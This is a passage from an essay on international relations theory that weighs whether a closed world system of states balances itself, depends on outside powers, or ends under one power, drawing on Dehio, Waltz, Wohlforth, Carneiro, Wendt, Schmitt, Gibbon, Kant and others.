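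They also disagreed about the years after 1945. Dehio believed that land power had overtaken sea power, and Thompson did not. Thompson's school measures sea power in this period by counting aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and their missiles, and by that count the United States still led. Missile submarines support Thompson's view, because an enemy that can hit every city on an island still cannot easily find them. But they protect a country by threatening retaliation, and cannot shield its factories and shipyards while it arms, as the Channel once shielded Britain's.

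### Zack's comparison with other state systems

In *Hegemonic war and grand strategy*, Aaron Zack (2017), a political scientist at Baruch College in New York, extends the theory beyond modern Europe to classical Greece, the Hellenistic kingdoms that Rome conquered, Renaissance Italy and the western hemisphere. The book's target is a rule Zack finds in Dehio, that a closed system whose members have fully developed their means of production and war will end as an empire.

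According to César López Rodríguez's review of Aaron M. Zack's *Hegemonic War and Grand Strategy* in the Spanish journal *Res Publica* (2019), Zack finds one clear confirmation of the rule and two exceptions. Rome confirms it, since no outside power intervened to stop Roman hegemony from turning into an empire. In Greece, however, Athens tried for hegemony and failed without outside intervention. In Italy in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, no state ever conquered the other main ones, so the balance did not depend on outside help. The Italian system was open, but Zack considers it a coincidence that it was both open and plural.

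Both exceptions are weaker than they look. Persia, which lay outside the Greek system, paid for much of the Spartan fleet that finally beat Athens. Zack also grants that division left the Greek cities too weak to resist Macedon. The Italian case is better evidence that several states can balance one another without outside help. But that balance ended in 1494, when France invaded and the Italians needed protection from the larger powers that began to fight over the peninsula.

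Zack concludes that a closed world need not become an empire but might exhaust itself in inconclusive wars for hegemony. To avoid this, Zack recommends a concert of the great powers. The United States is unusual in this scheme because it is both an island and a state the size of a continent. It has less reason to fear invasion than Britain had, but it has to deal with a single worldwide system, with no empty space left from which to bring in new counterweights. Zack also thinks Dehio oversimplified the Cold War. The Soviet Union failed to dominate Eurasia because western Europe, China and Japan had power of their own, which America supplemented.

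López Rodríguez accepts most of this but attacks the epilogue, where Zack predicts that migration from the south will probably destroy European culture. He calls these claims wrong and frivolous, asks when European culture was ever uniform or self-made, and complains that the epilogue abandons the preceding analysis. In *Response of Aaron M. Zack to the review of his book*, Zack (2020) replies that the concern with culture and barbarism is Dehio's own, and quotes several passages from *The Precarious Balance*. The quotations show that Dehio had these fears, but they are not evidence that migration will have the effect Zack predicts. The case for or against outside powers does not depend on that prediction.

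The reviewer, López Rodríguez, is mistaken in saying that nothing supports Zack's claim that Dehio regretted Germany's lack of a universal mission. Dehio made this complaint in the 1951 lecture, where he said that Spain had championed the Counter-Reformation and France the ideals of its revolution, but Germany lacked an idea that could win over other nations. This matters for the theory because a hegemon without such an idea finds it harder to persuade others to join the stronger side, which could be a reason for Germany's failure that has nothing to do with sea power.

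### Outside help or the challengers' own mistakes

All six bids for hegemony that Dehio examines failed, counting Germany's two separately, and he attributes the failures to powers from the edge of Europe. At least one such power took part in every case, so there is no bid opposed only by continental states to compare them with.

Six failures can establish little, because their significance depends on how often bids would have failed without any outside power. If half would have failed anyway, the chance of six failures in a row would be one in 64, and we would have good reason to look for a special cause. But if Europe was so hard to conquer that four bids in five would have failed anyway, the chance is about 26 per cent, and the failures need no special explanation. The bids were also not independent, because each rescue enlarged the power that carried out the next one.

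The course of each war is better evidence than the count. By 1812 Napoleon had beaten Austria several times and had crushed Prussia in the war of 1806–07, and by the summer of 1940 Germany had defeated France and had no equal on the continent west of the Soviet Union. In both cases the continental states had failed before powers on Europe's edge made the decisive difference. It is hard to see how those states could have recovered quickly on their own. The earlier cases are weaker evidence, because Austria fought Louis XIV on land and gained the most from the war, and France did much of the fighting against Charles V.

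The rival explanation is that the challengers lost through their own mistakes. Rasler and Thompson, who accept most of Dehio's theory, write that would-be hegemons "repeatedly made this same mistake" of provoking enemies on both flanks at once. Many Germans preferred this kind of explanation after 1918, because a country that had lost through avoidable errors could hope to do better next time. Dehio rejected it partly for that reason. He thought the errors were inherent in the challenger's role, because success on land made the challenger overconfident and an enemy it could not reach drove it to take larger risks.

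The weakness of this defence is that no evidence can refute a theory that treats every blunder as a product of the situation. Still, a war on two fronts is a mistake only if there is a second front, and Napoleon's defeat required both the outside powers and his error. He could not have lost an army in Russia if Russia had not existed. If he had not invaded, Britain would have remained unbeaten, but it could not have freed the continent with its navy alone.

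The attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 is the hardest case to classify. Hitler's 1939 pact with Stalin had spared him a second front, as Napoleon's 1807 peace with Russia had for a time. Both men then invaded Russia while Britain was still fighting. Hitler told his generals in July 1940 that Britain was holding out partly in the hope of Russian help, the kind of reasoning Dehio's theory predicts. But he had also wanted to conquer land in the east since the 1920s, and that ambition did not come from his failure to reach Britain.

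## The view that a closed system can balance itself

Dehio thought that the rise of America and Russia had used up the outside help on which Europe's balance depended. Kenneth Waltz concluded that the same two states would balance each other better than Europe's old powers had. He argued this in an article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and more fully in a book, *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A bipolar system has two great powers, and a multipolar system has three or more.

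### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz saw the lack of a periphery as an advantage. When several great powers compete, each can regard some regions as somebody else's business, and a would-be hegemon can grow while the others argue about who should stop it. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another would take on the job of resisting Germany. When there are only two world powers, neither can leave that job to someone else. Either one's gain may be the other's loss, so each watches the whole world and responds to the other's moves everywhere. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American government knew that no other state would save the South if it did nothing.

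Two powers also face less uncertainty than several do. Five powers can divide into two camps in fifteen ways, and two powers in only one. Waltz argued that in a multipolar system, states have to rely on allies as well as their own efforts, and that uncertainty about everyone's strength grows with the number of powers. An ally can also drag a great power into war. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary because the empire's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could oppose Britain and France's attack on Egypt because it did not depend on them to hold off the Soviet Union.

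Suppose X has 100 units of power, Y has 90, and each has five allies with 3 units each. X's side leads 115 to 105. If one of Y's allies changes sides, X's side leads 118 to 102. Y can make up the six-unit swing by enlarging its own forces by about seven per cent, which is within its control. A coalition of medium-power states cannot make up the loss of one of its larger members in this way.

Waltz admitted that two powers watching each other this closely would often overreact. He thought this better than the miscalculations of a multipolar system, because overreaction leads only to wasted spending and limited wars. The limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, and his own reasoning makes it hard to see why they were necessary. If the two leading powers are so strong that no third state can upset the balance, neither has much reason to fight over a small one, unless small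 states do matter, in which case the balance depends on allies.

In 1964 Waltz used "stability" to mean both that a system is peaceful and that it lasts. A two-power world could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* quotes Waltz's later admission that combining the two was a mistake.

### Nuclear weapons and oceans

Nuclear weapons let a weaker state protect itself without allies if it has a *second-strike force*, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could be fired in return. Suppose the weaker state has 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. If missile defences stopped half of the rest, five would still get through. The attacker would lose five cities even if it had ten times as many warheads and a far larger army. If it values the conquest at 10 and the five cities at 1,000,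 it should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one per cent.

In such a contest, the weaker state only has to keep a few warheads safe. It does not have to match the stronger one or find partners to make up the difference, so the usual rule that the side with the larger total wins does not apply. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, reports that most deterrence theorists think such forces make nuclear states cautious and the balance of conventional forces less important.

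But retaliation might be suicidal, so an attacker may doubt that a government would retaliate over anything less than its own survival. Defense Priorities cites this doubt as one reason nuclear states still compete in conventional arms. Nuclear states have also repeatedly looked for ways to win a nuclear war. A new method of finding submarines could cut the surviving warheads in the example from ten to none. One breakthrough could expose every rival in a closed system at once, while a system with outsiders might still include a distant power whose forces the attacker could not find.

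Nuclear weapons also protect their owners much better than they protect anyone else. Only nine states have them. A hegemon can control the foreign policy of many other states without conquering those nine, and its own weapons discourage anyone from intervening. The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States did not fight over either. So nuclear deterrence is a strong check on universal empire but a fairly weak one on hegemony.

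The American political scientist John Mearsheimer adds a second barrier to conquest, which he calls "the stopping power of water". In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that an army can rarely cross an ocean and land against a great power's defences. A state can therefore hope to dominate its own region but not the world, unless it gains clear nuclear superiority over all others. If he is right, a closed world still contains something like outside powers, because a hegemon in Asia could not easily reach the main resources of North America, or vice versa.

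In *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) counter this with the long record of conquest by sea. They also found that, after allowing for total military spending, countries with unusually large navies receive more diplomatic recognition and use force farther from home, but become involved in more military disputes. They argue that ships let leaders intervene where their interests are slight and leave just as easily, so nobody is sure whether they will stay. States with distant quarrels may build more ships, which would produce some of the same pattern. But the doubt Gartzke and Lindsay describe matters a great deal to a weak state that counts on a friend across the ocean, even if the water keeps that friend safe.

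### The Cold War as a test

For more than forty years the United States and the Soviet Union competed without fighting each other directly, and neither came to dominate the other's allies. They did this largely as Waltz described. According to Defense Priorities, the Soviet Union could deploy more troops in Europe, so the United States relied on better technology, especially nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union had nearly as many nuclear weapons as the United States in the 1970s, the Americans spent more on research to keep an advantage in quality.

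The balance also survived large changes of alignment. China became communist in 1949 and allied with Moscow, then quarrelled with it, and by the early 1970s was working with Washington. In a multipolar Europe, the loss of such a large ally might have started a general war. China's second change of side still helped the Americans, because it forced the Soviet Union to keep a large army on the Chinese border. Defense Priorities accepts Waltz's point that alliances mattered less than each superpower's own strength, but also lists the American partnership with China among history's successful coalitions. Alliances may have made the contest easier for the Americans without deciding it.

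The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. No enemy had invaded it, and no third power was ready to take its place. Waltz's theory explains why each of two great powers will work hard to keep up with the other, but effort does not guarantee that a state can keep up or hold together.

If one power collapses in a system with only two great powers, no other great power remains to balance the survivor. If every great power has a one per cent chance of collapsing in any year, independently of the others, the chance that two powers both last forty years is about 45 per cent. With five powers, the chance that at least two last that long is about 96 per cent. The one per cent figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out the wars in which multipolar systems lose members. The example still shows why having only two powers, which reduces uncertainty about who must act, also increases the damage if one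 of them fails.

The Cold War supports Waltz on peace between great powers, though nuclear weapons may explain more of that peace than the number of powers does. We cannot separate the two causes, because the only bipolar period in modern world politics was also nuclear almost from the start. Bipolarity does poorly if we judge systems by how long they last. The two-power world lasted less than fifty years, while Europe's multipolar system lasted more than four centuries, admittedly with outside help.

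### Why others did not combine against the United States

After 1991 many theorists expected the other powers to form an alliance against the United States. Simms (2011), in *Introduction*, recalls talk of an alliance between China and Russia when NATO attacked Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, and of a European one when America invaded Iraq in 2003. Neither alliance formed, although the European Union, China and other centres of power together had enough economic strength to match the United States.

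Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this should surprise nobody. In a unipolar system, one great power is far ahead of the rest. Wohlforth thought the American lead was too large for a coalition to overcome, because coalitions usually hold together badly. Two oceans also separate the United States from its potential rivals, which are close to one another in Eurasia, so a rival that builds up its strength to challenge Washington alarms its neighbours long before it alarms the Americans. Wohlforth expected such a world to be peaceful as well as lasting, since no state could fight the leader for first place. The main danger he saw was that the United States would lose interest and withdraw.

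Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth extended the argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008). They wrote that balancing against the United States would long remain "prohibitively costly", and found that international institutions, trade and worries about legitimacy did little to restrain the country. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, they advised that the United States had about twenty years, until about 2028, to reshape the international system.

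In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Davide Fiammenghi tries to reconcile this view with the older theory that states balance against the strongest. As a weak state gains relative power, it becomes more secure, because it attracts allies and deters enemies. Past a certain point, its allies start to fear its control and neutral states join its enemies, so further gains make it less secure. France, for example, was stronger in 1807 than in 1739 but in more danger. If the state keeps growing, it may reach what Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold, where no possible coalition can beat it, so the others give up and join it. On this account, Macedon and Rome reached this threshold.

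A rising state reaches the second point on this curve with less power in a closed system. Suppose the other members have 60 units of power between them. The rising state passes the second point once it has more than 60. If an outsider with another 50 units would join the resistance, the rising state needs more than 110. Members of a closed system therefore have less time between when balancing begins and when it becomes hopeless. Fiammenghi measures relative power, so he assumes that the others cannot catch up by building up their own strength. That assumption is often reasonable over a few years, but may not be over decades.

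Critics disputed both that American primacy was peaceful and that it would last. Monteiro counted thirteen years of American war in the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, all against much weaker states that had no other great power to protect them. Christopher Layne disagreed with scholars who thought American hegemony was too strong and too benevolent to resist. According to Simms, Layne argued after the 2008 financial crisis that overstretch was already ending the unipolar era, and predicted threats to the dollar and steep cuts in American military spending. Simms was cautious about this because similar forecasts of decline had appeared just before the Soviet collapse.

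Erik Voeten, writing in the same journal issue, accepted that nobody was balancing. Voeten thought other states were instead pursuing their own short-term interests, because the absence of a rival superpower had freed them as well as the United States. In the early 1980s, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted new American missiles although most Germans wanted to postpone them. In 2002, Gerhard Schröder could oppose the invasion of Iraq before an election without worrying about a Soviet threat. Voeten also suggested that Saddam Hussein would not have dared to seize Kuwait under the Cold War system.

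If hegemony means effective control over other states' foreign policy, Voeten's examples suggest that the United States had much less of it than its share of world power implied. A closed system can evidently stay unbalanced for decades without becoming an empire. This supports those who think an outside power unnecessary, but it is not the outcome Waltz predicted. The United States was restrained partly by the nuclear forces of Russia and China, the cost of occupying hostile countries, and its own limited aims. A leading state with other aims might have used the same advantage differently.

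### What states did about land powers and sea powers

Jack Levy and William Thompson offer another explanation for the missing coalition. Their first study, *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005), looked at how the European great powers treated the strongest land power among them between 1495 and 1999. They summarise the result in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007). Great powers regularly combined against a land power that came close to hegemony, but not against one that was merely the strongest.

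The second study, from 2010, found that states were more likely to join the leading sea power than to combine against it. Levy and Thompson looked separately at Europe and the worldwide maritime system. In each, they compared how concentrated power was with how often the great powers allied for or against the leader and how large those alliances were. They concluded that America's allies after 1991 were behaving as states had always behaved toward the leading sea power, and that balance-of-power theory had never applied to such powers.

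In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), Levy and Thompson add that sea powers want markets more than territory and have smaller armies for invading other states. Other states may also want the sea power's help against a stronger neighbour, or a place in the trading system it runs. Levy and Thompson count today's leading air and space power as the successor to the old sea powers.

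The first finding, that European states combined against a land power only when it was nearly dominant, is weaker support for this view than it seems. Those states could wait safely because their coalitions included Britain and Russia, which could bring in strength from beyond the challenger's reach. If states in a closed system waited as long, the challenger might already be too strong. The figures come from an open system, so they cannot show that the same behaviour would be enough in a closed one.

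The finding about sea powers suggests a different risk. If states join the leading sea power as it grows, they may never resist it, and it could pass Fiammenghi's second threshold with everyone's consent. Levy and Thompson would answer that such a leader has little reason or ability to conquer other great powers. This has mostly been true of Britain and America, though Britain conquered territory in India and Africa. Their argument also depends on the leader remaining the same kind of power. States that had disarmed under its protection would have few ways to resist if it later wanted to control their governments.

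Counting alliances also has limits, because a few determined great powers can matter more than the number of states on each side. Fiammenghi points out that France was in growing danger even though many states had joined Napoleon and Austria fought him almost alone in 1809. Coalitions can also form and lose, so the number of coalitions is weak evidence of how often they won.

### China's growth inside the system

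China is the best evidence that a closed system can produce a new counterweight from within. According to World Bank figures, its economy grew from about 6 per cent of the size of America's in 1990 to about three quarters in 2021, at market exchange rates. It fell back to about 65 per cent in 2024 as Chinese growth slowed and the dollar rose. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's military spending in 2024 at $314 billion, against $997 billion for the United States. It put China's nuclear stockpile at about 600 warheads in early 2025, against some 3,700 for the United States, but a country can have a second-strike force without matching its rival's stockpile.

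Scholars who accept such figures still disagree about how many great powers there are. Jennifer Lind, in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), compared China with past great powers and concluded that the world again has two superpowers. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar, and that the American lead had shrunk but not disappeared. Defense Priorities counts three great powers, including Russia, each strongest in its own region. American leaders also differ in how they describe the world. In January 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, spoke of a return to a multipolar world, and in October President Trump called a meeting with China's leader "the G2".

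Much of the dispute comes from how power is measured. By most Western estimates, the Soviet economy never grew much beyond half the size of America's, so anyone who calls the Cold War bipolar has a good economic reason to call the present bipolar too. Brooks and Wohlforth put more weight on advanced technology and the ability to use force anywhere in the world, where the American lead is wider. The Soviet army was also stationed in the middle of Europe, while China would have to cross water to reach Taiwan or Japan. Defense Priorities thinks this geography and resistance from China's neighbours make it unlikely that China could dominate Eurasia.

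If Lind is right, the system had a second superpower again within about thirty years of losing one. That is fast by historical standards, but a ruthless hegemon could do a great deal in that time. A rising power also does not stop growing once it matches the hegemon. If China had kept growing at its earlier pace, the other powers would eventually have needed a counterweight to China.

The way China grew is a further reason for caution. Voeten notes that its export industries depended entirely on access to world markets, which China secured through bilateral deals and by joining the World Trade Organization. Congress was easier to persuade because American fears about China's long-term growth were weak. Voeten also thinks China may have concentrated on its economy because it had no hope of challenging the United States militarily. China thus grew in a system whose strongest member bought its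 goods and let it in. A hegemon determined to keep its lead would have had good reason to shut China out in the 1990s, when it had the least to lose by doing so.

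## The view that a closed system ends under one power

A hegemon that used its lead to keep others weak might never face a new rival. Several writers go further and argue that a closed system will eventually end under one ruler or one government. They disagree about whether this will happen by conquest or by consent, and about whether single rule would last.

### Conquests that add up

The British theorist Martin Wight observed, in papers published after his death as *Systems of States* (1977), that most systems of states had ended in a universal empire. He asked whether any had escaped this, and sketched a reason why every system might end this way. A system lasts only as long as its balance of power, balances are unstable, and one of their breakdowns will eventually leave a single winner.

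IR Folks from Times Past's *The Political Skeleton of International Relations* (2013) reprints part of another of Wight's books, *Power Politics*. In it, Wight defines a dominant power as one that can measure its strength against all its rivals combined. He thought every such power hoped to unite all of international society under itself, and usually appealed to some idea to justify this unity. The Habsburgs stood for international Catholicism, and Napoleon spread the benefits of the French Revolution. Dehio thought Germany had lacked such an idea. Wight agreed that Hitler had almost nothing to offer mankind, but noted that Hitler still persuaded many people outside Germany.

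To keep one power from taking over the system, coalitions have to defeat every bid for hegemony. If each bid has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 88 per cent. Losing the outside powers makes each bid more likely to succeed. If each bid's chance rises to 25 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches about 87 per cent after only seven bids.

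Where conquests are cumulative, each one also improves the conqueror's chances of making the next. Rome grew in this way under the late republic, though Chase-Dunn, Anderson and Turchin point out in *Global state formation* (2005) that distance eventually makes further expansion too expensive. According to the political scientist David Wilkinson, the usual method is a "duck shoot". Chase-Dunn explains in *World State Formation* (1990) that the rising state defeats the other great powers one by one and avoids fighting too many at once.

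Wight's observation is less useful as a forecast than it sounds, because it covers only systems that have ended and leaves out any that might last forever. Older systems could also end by merging into larger ones, as the Italian system did after 1494. A worldwide system has nothing larger to merge into, so unification under one power is one of the few ways it could end.

### Losers with nowhere to go

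The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro developed a theory about the first states that writers have since applied to the whole world. In 1953 he did fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in an independent village of about 145 people. Their farming produced more per unit of land or labour than Inca farming, yet the Inca ruled some ten million people. A food surplus therefore could not be enough to produce a state. War could not be enough either, since villages fought one another in Amazonia as well as in Peru.

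In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro traced the different outcomes of war in Amazonia and coastal Peru to whether the losers could move away. In Amazonia, a defeated village could clear another patch of forest and live about as well as before. On the coast of Peru, people farmed short river valleys enclosed by desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms, stronger chiefdoms conquered weaker ones, and in some valleys one chiefdom came to rule the whole valley.

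Carneiro called this condition *circumscription*, and also found it in Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Valley of Mexico and the islands of Polynesia. Neighbouring villages can also trap people, as deserts do. Fish and fertile mud drew so many people to the banks of the Amazon that a defeated village could not move inland, because other villages occupied the land behind it. Powerful chiefdoms arose along the river, though Carneiro thought the process took longer where some people could still leave. The highlands of New Guinea are difficult for his theory to explain, because people farmed crowded, enclosed valleys there for thousands of years without forming states.

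Carneiro's theory applies less well to modern states than it seems to. It seems to predict a world state because the earth as a whole is as enclosed as a Peruvian valley. But states such as France and Poland could never move as a village can. Europe's settled states were already circumscribed in 1500, and they remained divided for the next four centuries. A state that was losing needed allies, and new land would have been of little use to it. The theory explains why the defeated obey, but not why the same side should keep winning.

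### Dates taken from a curve

Carneiro also used the growth of states to make a forecast. In the lecture he estimated that the number of independent political units peaked around 1500 BC at about half a million, most of them villages. By 2005 there were 193. He had earlier estimated 600,000 for 1000 BC, a figure that *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) cites as evidence of a long trend. The two estimates cannot both be right, because 600,000 is higher than the supposed peak.

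In 1978 Carneiro extended the trend of the previous two thousand years and concluded that a world state would most probably exist by about AD 2300. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the number of political units kept falling at its average rate since 1000 BC, it would halve about every 260 years and reach one around AD 4000. To fall from 193 to one by 2300, it would have to halve about every 39 years. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, fitted a quadratic curve to the political integration of 289 archaeological traditions over 12,000 years and expected a world state by AD 5000.

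Choosing a different starting date can reverse the forecast. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies became independent, so a curve that started in 1945 would point towards more states. Chase-Dunn adds that the long trend is uneven. Empires rise and fall, and the largest size any has reached increases in occasional great jumps, so we cannot use the record to predict when the next jump will come.

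Nearly all of the curve's fall from half a million to 193 happened because states and chiefdoms absorbed villages, which gives little reason to think that the United States, China and Russia will absorb one another. Carneiro also became less definite about the date. In an interview published with the lecture, he still called the trend irresistible, but said that a world state would take hundreds of years to develop, and perhaps thousands.

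### Wendt's argument from weapons and recognition

Carneiro said in the same interview that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. Wendt, an American political scientist, argues that they eventually will. He defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or leader, and he thinks something like a completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify.

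One of the forces in Wendt's theory is military technology. States that fear one another look for better weapons, and when one state gets them, the others have to catch up or risk defeat, so war becomes more destructive. With nuclear missiles, no state can be sure of protecting its people by itself. But he does not think fear alone would produce a world state. The threat of retaliation makes a nuclear stand-off bearable, and even governments that would all gain from a common authority may not trust one another enough to set one up.

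He therefore adds a motive from the German philosopher Hegel, the desire for *recognition*, which means that others accept that a person or group has rights they must respect. People who lack recognition will struggle for it, so any order that denies it to some of its members is unstable in the long run. Wendt thinks that this desire and the growing destructiveness of war push the world through five stages.

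In the first stage, states accept no limits on what they may do to one another. One of them might conquer the rest, but unless it recognised the conquered peoples as equals, they would eventually break away. If no state can win, they tire of fighting and accept one another's sovereignty. They then form a society of states, which still allows limited wars. As those wars become more destructive, the people who have to fight them press their leaders to stop.

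States in the third stage settle their disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor. Those that do help one another are more likely to survive, so the system moves on to collective security, in which all members defend any member that is attacked. Even then, any member could leave and rearm, and everyone's rights still depend on the goodwill of others. Wendt argues that only a world state, a common authority able to enforce these rights, would make them secure. The system may skip stages or slip back, but he holds that it will always move forward again. He guesses that a world state will take another 100 to 200 years to form, though he says his argument does not depend on this estimate.

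The great powers have the least to gain from the last step to a world state, but Wendt argues that destructive weapons will spread to small states and armed groups until refusing to recognize these states and groups becomes more dangerous than recognizing them.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that Wendt neglects human choice while also relying on it, and that talk of inevitability draws attention away from the conditions that might make a world state possible. At the last step of Wendt's argument, great powers that feel threatened by small nuclear states could accept a common authority, but they could also try to disarm those states by force, or deter them as they deter one another now. Wendt makes a fair case that a world state could come about by consent, but his reasons why leaders might choose one do not guarantee that they will. It is also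 hard to say what could prove him wrong, because he allows any number of setbacks and sets no deadline.

### Schmitt's three outcomes

In a 1955 essay on the new order of the earth, the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, described rule by a single power as only one of three ways the Cold War could end. The winner might take over the whole planet and run it as it pleased. The United States, as a larger island with an air force as well as a navy, might instead hold the balance among the other powers, as Britain once had. Or several large regional blocs might form and balance one another.

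Schmitt's second outcome requires the other states to rely on a balancer that is inside the system and stronger than any of them. Britain held the balance in Europe while building an empire outside it, but a worldwide balancer has no outside region in which to expand. The arrangement would last only as long as the United States preferred holding the balance to ruling, or as long as the other states could still combine against it.

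He had favoured regional blocs since 1939, when he called such a region a *Grossraum*, or "great space". One leading power would set each bloc's political direction, and outside powers would have no right to intervene. He pointed to the Monroe Doctrine, by which the United States had warned Europe to stay out of the Americas. In 1939, however, his idea also served Germany's claim to dominate central and eastern Europe. Such blocs would prevent a universal empire but leave the smaller states worse off. Poland, for example, would have lived next to a hegemon, and although several outside powers would still have existed, none would have been allowed to help it.

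### Whether a single power would last

Wight's argument that one victory is enough assumes that the victory is permanent. If a divided world had a 5 per cent chance of uniting in any century, and unity could never be undone, it would almost certainly unite eventually. But if a united world also had a 20 per cent chance of breaking up in any century, the world would be united only about a fifth of the time in the long run. Wilkinson, whose figures Chase-Dunn reports, counted about twenty-three universal empires in history, with an average life of around 200 years, and found that separate states usually re-emerged afterwards. Unlike a world empire, however, those empires had outsiders on their borders.

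In the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon remarked that a man who offended a modern tyrant could easily find refuge in another country. But Rome had filled the known world, which became "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Beyond its frontiers they could see only ocean, desert, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would gladly hand them back.

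Gibbon also considered what would happen if barbarians overran Europe again. He thought this unlikely, but wrote in 1781 that ten thousand ships would then carry the survivors to America, where European civilisation would revive. He saw America as a place where knowledge and institutions could survive after the balance of power had failed, whereas Canning later wanted the New World to restore the balance.

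He thought that long peace and uniform government had slowly weakened the Romans' courage and talent, while competition kept the states of modern Europe active. He thus assumed that a government without rivals decays from within. But peoples from beyond the frontier did much to bring down the western empire, so we cannot infer from its fall how long a decayed empire would last with nobody outside it.

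Immanuel Kant expected the decay alone to bring down a universal monarchy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government extends its reach, so such a monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He therefore preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to a single power that had outgrown the rest.

Kant's argument assumes that a ruler's control weakens as the state grows. If orders pass through five levels of officials and each level carries out 90 per cent of what it receives, about 59 per cent of the ruler's orders are carried out in the end. If each level carries out 99 per cent, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. Better communications and supervision could therefore remove much of the problem, and Wendt thinks technology has already made it possible to enforce authority across the planet.

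Disloyal officials are harder to deal with than careless ones. Carneiro describes how the paramount chief of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left conquered chiefs in office. By 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute. A party of visiting Spaniards helped Coosa subdue the rebels, so outsiders do not always help the weaker side. In Virginia, the chief Powhatan avoided the problem by replacing local chiefs with his own brothers and sons. Carneiro assumes that conquered units will break away when they can, unless the ruler replaces the people who could lead them.

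Bryan Caplan, an American economist, reached the opposite conclusion to Kant's in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat". He noted that Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and that the Soviet Union and China relaxed their rule after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. Richer and freer countries encouraged this change by showing officials and subjects that people could live differently. He argued that a world totalitarian state would have no foreign enemies to defeat it or foreign examples to discredit it, and could stagnate without being overtaken. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that such a state would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

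Caplan assumes that totalitarian rule weakens mainly through succession and comparison with other countries. North Korea casts some doubt on both. The Kim family has twice passed power from father to son and kept control, even though South Koreans, just across the border, speak the same language and are far richer. A foreign example is evidently not enough to bring down a government that seals its borders. Removing all such examples might therefore prolong a regime less than Caplan thinks, but a regime may also need less help to survive than he supposes.

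Wendt thinks a world empire would fall because subject peoples it did not recognise as equals would resist it, while a world state that treated everyone as equals could last. He considers whether a world state would need an outsider to define itself against, and suggests the memory of past wars could serve instead, as Germany today defines itself partly against the Nazi state. But he admits that very unequal societies have survived for long periods because people accepted their place or could not organise a revolt. Rebels against a world empire would also have no foreign government to arm or shelter them.

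Gibbon and Caplan could both be right about rivals. A world government without rivals might become less competent and yet be in less danger, because there would be no outside power to take advantage of its weakness. Only its own officials, soldiers or provinces could bring it down.

A single power that decayed would not necessarily break up, either. Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival. A singleton could be a mild government or a tyranny, and one could turn into the other. China became much less totalitarian after Mao without splitting up, but the Soviet Union loosened its rule in the 1980s and then broke into fifteen states.

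## What older state systems show about closure and outsiders

Waltz and Wight disagree about facts as well as theory. If systems without new entrants usually fall to one power, a closed world is in more danger than Waltz believed. But a newcomer strong enough to rescue a system may also be strong enough to conquer it. Modern Europe alone is not enough to test either possibility, because it is only one system and had outside powers throughout, but older systems provide more cases.

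### Eight cases beyond modern Europe

William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and six colleagues made the broadest attempt to use this older evidence. They published it in 2007, in the article *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* and in the book edited by Kaufman and colleagues. The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the Greek states when Rome arrived, ancient India, China before unification, the rise of Rome, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

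The group tested Waltz's claims that in every age states respond to a would-be hegemon mainly by balancing against it, and that systems therefore usually have two or more great powers. To test the first claim, they looked for alliances, rearmament and copying of the leader's methods, and counted these as balancing only when a state aimed them at the strongest power. To test the second, they counted the decades that systems had spent with one, two or several great powers.

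In the eight cases, hegemony was the outcome "over and over again". When the group counted decades across a wider body of data, balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and they concluded that history has no general tendency towards either. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached a similar view after reviewing four books on the subject. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon wrote that the stronger versions of the theory could not be reconciled with the evidence. A weaker version might be, if it kept Waltz's account of why states balance but dropped the prediction that a balance will result. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the study in a 2009 comment, *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, in the journal that had published it, and the group defended it there.

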